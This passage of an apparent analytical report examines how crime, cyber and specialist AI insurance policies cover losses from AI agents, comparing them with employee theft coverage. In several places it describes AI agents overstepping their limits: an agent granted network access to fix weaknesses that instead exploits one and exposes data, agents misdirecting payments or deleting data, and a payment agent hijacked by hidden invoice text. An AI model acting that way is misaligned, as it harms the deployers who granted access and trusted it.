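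A customer that loses this coverage may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no admitted product replaced it. Admitted insurers are licensed by the state and generally file their policy forms and prices with its regulator. Surplus lines insurers, which take unusual risks, have more freedom over both. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes her as saying that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

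The ISO exclusions change little for the losses most similar to those that employee theft insurance covers. General liability insurance pays for harm to others, so it would never have covered a deployer whose agent sent the deployer's own money to the wrong account. The exclusions matter much more when an agent injures or defames an outsider.

### Crime policies still describe human employees

None of the three ISO endorsements applies to the crime program, and no insurer appears to have announced a crime or fidelity form that excludes AI. These policies therefore still neither expressly cover nor exclude AI, but most agent misconduct already falls outside them because they require an employee to be a natural person.

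Wells also advises companies to check their coverage for fraudulent transfers, which differs between insurers. Some wording could require a natural person to have given the fraudulent instruction. Such wording might not cover a payment that a criminal orders using an AI-generated voice, although Wells thinks insurers intend to cover this. A deployer should also check whether the policy requires an employee to have relied on the instruction. If it does, it may not pay when an AI agent reads the message and sends the money itself.

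The same $400,000 loss can therefore lead to three different claims. If a caller uses a fake voice to persuade a clerk to make the payment, crime or cyber coverage for fraudulent instructions will probably apply. If hidden text in an invoice hijacks a payment agent, coverage may depend on whether the policy requires a human victim. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account with no outsider involved, there is no fraudulent instruction and no dishonest employee, so the crime and cyber insurers may both refuse to pay.

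Chubb warns that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once, including cyber, crime and professional liability. This overlap can help a deployer that has all three, but it also lets each insurer argue that another should pay. A deployer could avoid some of these disputes by buying the policies from one insurer or by making sure the policies specify which one pays first.

### How cyber insurers are changing their terms

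Cyber insurance covers many costs that crime policies leave out, such as income lost during an interruption and the expense of restoring systems. But most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an intrusion or an employee stealing data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, says in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) that some losses caused by agents will clearly qualify. Coverage is less clear when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of a login.

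One example is an agent that a company allows onto its network to fix security weaknesses, but that instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. An insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the company gave the agent access. The company could reply that it gave the agent permission to repair the network, not to explore it. Crime insurers' exclusion for people or entities with authorized access leads to a similar dispute.

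Since the attacks by AI developers' own agents, cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing coverage applies.

- MSIG's head of cyber for North America, Ryan Kratz, said that insurers would need to review their wording continually as AI became able to find weaknesses and attack by itself.
- QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, its cyber policy still covers the resulting losses. It calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
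- Beazley said that customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks. In September it launched a "clarifying endorsement" that expressly addresses AI-related events within its existing coverage, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

QBE's position helps when an agent's actions lead to an event that a cyber policy already covers, such as a data breach. It helps less when an agent uses its own login to pay the wrong supplier, because no conventional cyber incident follows.

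Some insurers are also discussing exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters (in a report carried by Claims Journal) that one concern is a single model or platform causing losses at many organizations at once. Another is an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not count as a cyber event. Excluding such decisions would be similar to fidelity insurers' refusal to cover bookkeeping errors. However, "as designed" is hard to apply to AI agents because their developers don't specify each decision in advance.

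Other cyber insurers have added AI coverage by endorsement. Coalition's endorsement, which predates the 2026 incidents, widened its definition of a security failure or data breach to include events in which AI causes computer security to fail. It also extended funds transfer fraud coverage to instructions sent using deepfakes or other AI technology, Insurtech Insights reports. Coalition offered the endorsement on US surplus lines policies and Canadian cyber policies, according to Insurance Business' *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*. In July 2026, BOXX added affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to its policy for businesses, according to Recamara's (2026) *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy*.

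The Coalition endorsement mostly addresses AI as a cause of security failures or as a criminal's tool. Agent misconduct could qualify as a security failure if the agent disabled a security control or exposed data. A payment that the agent misdirected by itself probably wouldn't qualify as funds transfer fraud, which requires a fraudulent instruction.

An endorsement that adds AI to a policy can still reduce what the customer recovers. In April 2026, the broker Assured (2026) responded to a Financial Times article about cyber insurers setting sublimits, or lower caps within a policy, for certain AI losses. These included regulatory fines for misusing AI and "LLMjacking", the unauthorized use of a company's AI systems. Assured thought the article was too negative, because most cyber policies didn't expressly cover LLMjacking and a sublimit made payment more certain.

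Whether a sublimit helps the customer depends on what the old wording would have paid. Suppose an insurer adds a $100,000 sublimit for LLMjacking to a policy with a $5 million limit. The customer would then receive $100,000 for a $1 million loss. The old policy, which didn't mention LLMjacking, might have paid the full $1 million or nothing. Ignoring legal costs and the deductible, the sublimit gives a higher average payment only if the customer had less than a 10% chance of winning the claim. A customer that dislikes uncertainty might prefer the sublimit even if that chance were somewhat higher.

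### The claims insurers expected in October

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over AI agents that go out of control, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). Insurers and their lawyers were studying whether policies would cover any lawsuits over incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Insurance executives also thought that leaders of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, could face lawsuits over their models' behavior, which directors' and officers' insurance might have to cover.

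These expected claims are very different from employee theft claims. Directors' and officers' insurance would protect the leaders of the company that developed the agent against lawsuits that shareholders or outsiders might bring. It wouldn't repay an ordinary deployer whose agent had misdirected money. The report concerned claims that insurers were preparing for, not claims they had paid.

By December, lawyers were considering how such disputes might affect insurance brokers that use AI agents themselves. Dru Corfield of SDV Fenchurch warned about the risk, but *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, 2026) describes a rogue agent in broking as still largely theoretical.

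### Policies written for AI

Specialist policies are built around the AI system rather than a security breach. Sellers include Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, as well as AXA XL and the reinsurer Munich Re, whose product is called aiSure. These companies cover risks including model underperformance, hallucinations and intellectual property infringement, according to Claims Journal.

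Coverage for underperformance works like a performance guarantee. Suppose a vendor promises that its payment agent will get at least 99% of payments right, and a policy covers the cost of errors beyond the allowed 1%. If the agent makes 10,000 payments in a quarter and gets 150 wrong, its accuracy is 98.5%, and the policy pays for 50 errors. If it instead sends one $1 million payment to a stranger and gets the other 9,999 right, its accuracy is 99.99%, and the policy pays nothing.

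Unlike a performance guarantee, an employee theft policy can pay for one enormous theft by an otherwise excellent clerk, but it never pays for an honest clerk who makes too many mistakes. A deployer worried most about rare misconduct could therefore buy a performance guarantee and still have no protection against it. To cover that loss, the guarantee would need a second trigger for a single unauthorized act.

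A guarantee can improve safety, though. If the agent's vendor buys the policy and the premium depends on test results, the vendor has a financial reason to make the agent more accurate.

Hallucination coverage is often closer to professional liability insurance than to employee dishonesty insurance. Professional liability insurance pays when a business's poor advice or service harms a customer, as the advice from Air Canada's chatbot did. Intellectual property claims also usually come from outsiders. Neither kind of claim requires the agent to have exceeded its authority, so an agent can cause an insured loss while following every instruction.

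The quarterly tests in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 standard are the closest equivalent on the market to the controls that crime underwriters ask about. But the standard doesn't specify which losses an insurer will pay for. A deployer would have to check whether one of the company's policies covers loss of the deployer's own money, deleted data, and acts that broke the agent's instructions before treating it as a replacement for employee theft coverage.

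### The products beside employee theft coverage

The table compares employee theft coverage with two groups of products. Terms vary within both groups, and specialist AI policies have no standard form like ISO's crime form.

| | Employee theft coverage | Cyber policy with an AI endorsement | Specialist AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured act | Theft by an employee | Security failure or data breach, including some that AI causes; often fraudulent transfers | Underperformance, hallucination or intellectual property infringement |
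| Insured party | The employer, for its own loss | The business whose systems or data are affected, for its own costs and often for claims against it | The AI's seller or user, depending on the policy |
| Exclusions | Theft by owners, known dishonest employees, indirect loss | Vary; some insurers are discussing one for failures shared by many customers | Vary by policy |
| Controls | Separation of duties, dual approval, bank reconciliation | Security controls such as multi-factor authentication | Tests of the AI system, quarterly for AIUC-1 certificates |
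| Pricing basis | Past claims, type of business, staff with access to money | Mainly the company's size and sector | Little claims history, so tests and judgment matter more |
| Limit | A stated amount for each occurrence | A stated amount, sometimes with a lower sublimit for AI losses | Set in each policy |

Cyber coverage is the most similar to employee theft coverage in whose losses it pays for, because much of it reimburses the policyholder directly. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, it may be more useful than employee theft coverage, since it can pay to restore data, which the crime form doesn't treat as covered property. But the deployer must first show that the deletion was a security event, and an insurer could call it an authorized agent's mistake instead.

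The controls are also different. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder for an outsider to take over an account, but it doesn't restrain an agent that already has a login. Hinton reports Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure depends on what counts as an AI incident, and Kenneally's company benefits if insurers want different evidence. But her general point is correct for misconduct by an agent with valid access, because an underwriter who asks only about passwords and firewalls won't learn whether the agent can delete the backups.

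Specialist policies are closer to employee theft coverage in that they can require tests of the agent itself. But most of the risks they advertise concern the quality of the agent's work or claims by outsiders. To get the closest equivalent to employee theft coverage, a deployer would need to combine the cyber policy's protection for the deployer's own losses with a specialist policy's testing requirements, and add a trigger for unauthorized acts.

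### Claims, sales and forecasts

Total paid claims and loss ratios do not appear to be public for policies that specifically cover AI agents. Allianz has published some information about AI claims in general, but not the figures an underwriter would need to price coverage for an agent.

In November 2026, Allianz Commercial said it was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the insurer's press release, gives two examples, one involving accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and the other involving shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Neither example involves an agent harming its own deployer.

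Businesses ranked AI second among their risks in Allianz's 2026 survey, but it would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in the company's commercial claims data. Allianz argues that the data understate the problem because insurers record many AI losses under older categories, including cyber and crime. Most insurers are not yet set up to track claims caused by AI, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Employees may also use AI tools without approval, which makes AI's role in a loss harder to trace.

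This explanation is plausible, but it makes Allianz's "tip of the iceberg" warning difficult to test. Few recorded losses could mean that AI causes few losses, or that nobody labels them as AI losses. Allianz's *AI Risk* also says that AI often aggravates a loss rather than directly causing it. If a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email and a clerk pays a false invoice, an insurer could reasonably record a fraud, an AI loss or both. Insurers could reduce some of this ambiguity by recording whether an AI agent took the action that caused each loss, separately from whether a criminal used AI.

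Shareholders filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States from January to August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. These cases concern what companies told investors about AI. They are evidence that directors' and officers' insurers will have more claims, but a fidelity insurer can learn almost nothing from them about how often an agent misdirects money.

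Most of the forecasts cover cyber insurance or cyberattacks in general, not insurance for AI agent misconduct. Munich Re expects the global cyber insurance market to grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion in 2030, or roughly 13% a year, but most of that coverage has nothing to do with AI agents. The broker Aon expects generative AI to play a part in nearly 20% of cyberattacks by 2027, which concerns attackers' methods rather than misconduct by a company's own agent. Both companies sell or arrange insurance, as does the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose staff helped write the prediction that AI agent coverage will have limits in the billions by 2030.

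Evidence of actual sales is much harder to find. The $15 million that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised in 2025 came from investors, so it isn't evidence of demand for its policies. The sale closest to employee dishonesty insurance is the special policy for the commercial real estate firm that wanted its agent covered as a regular employee. At least one deployer, then, wanted such protection enough to buy it, but no one can tell whether the price was right unless insurers publish how many similar policies they sell and how much they pay out.
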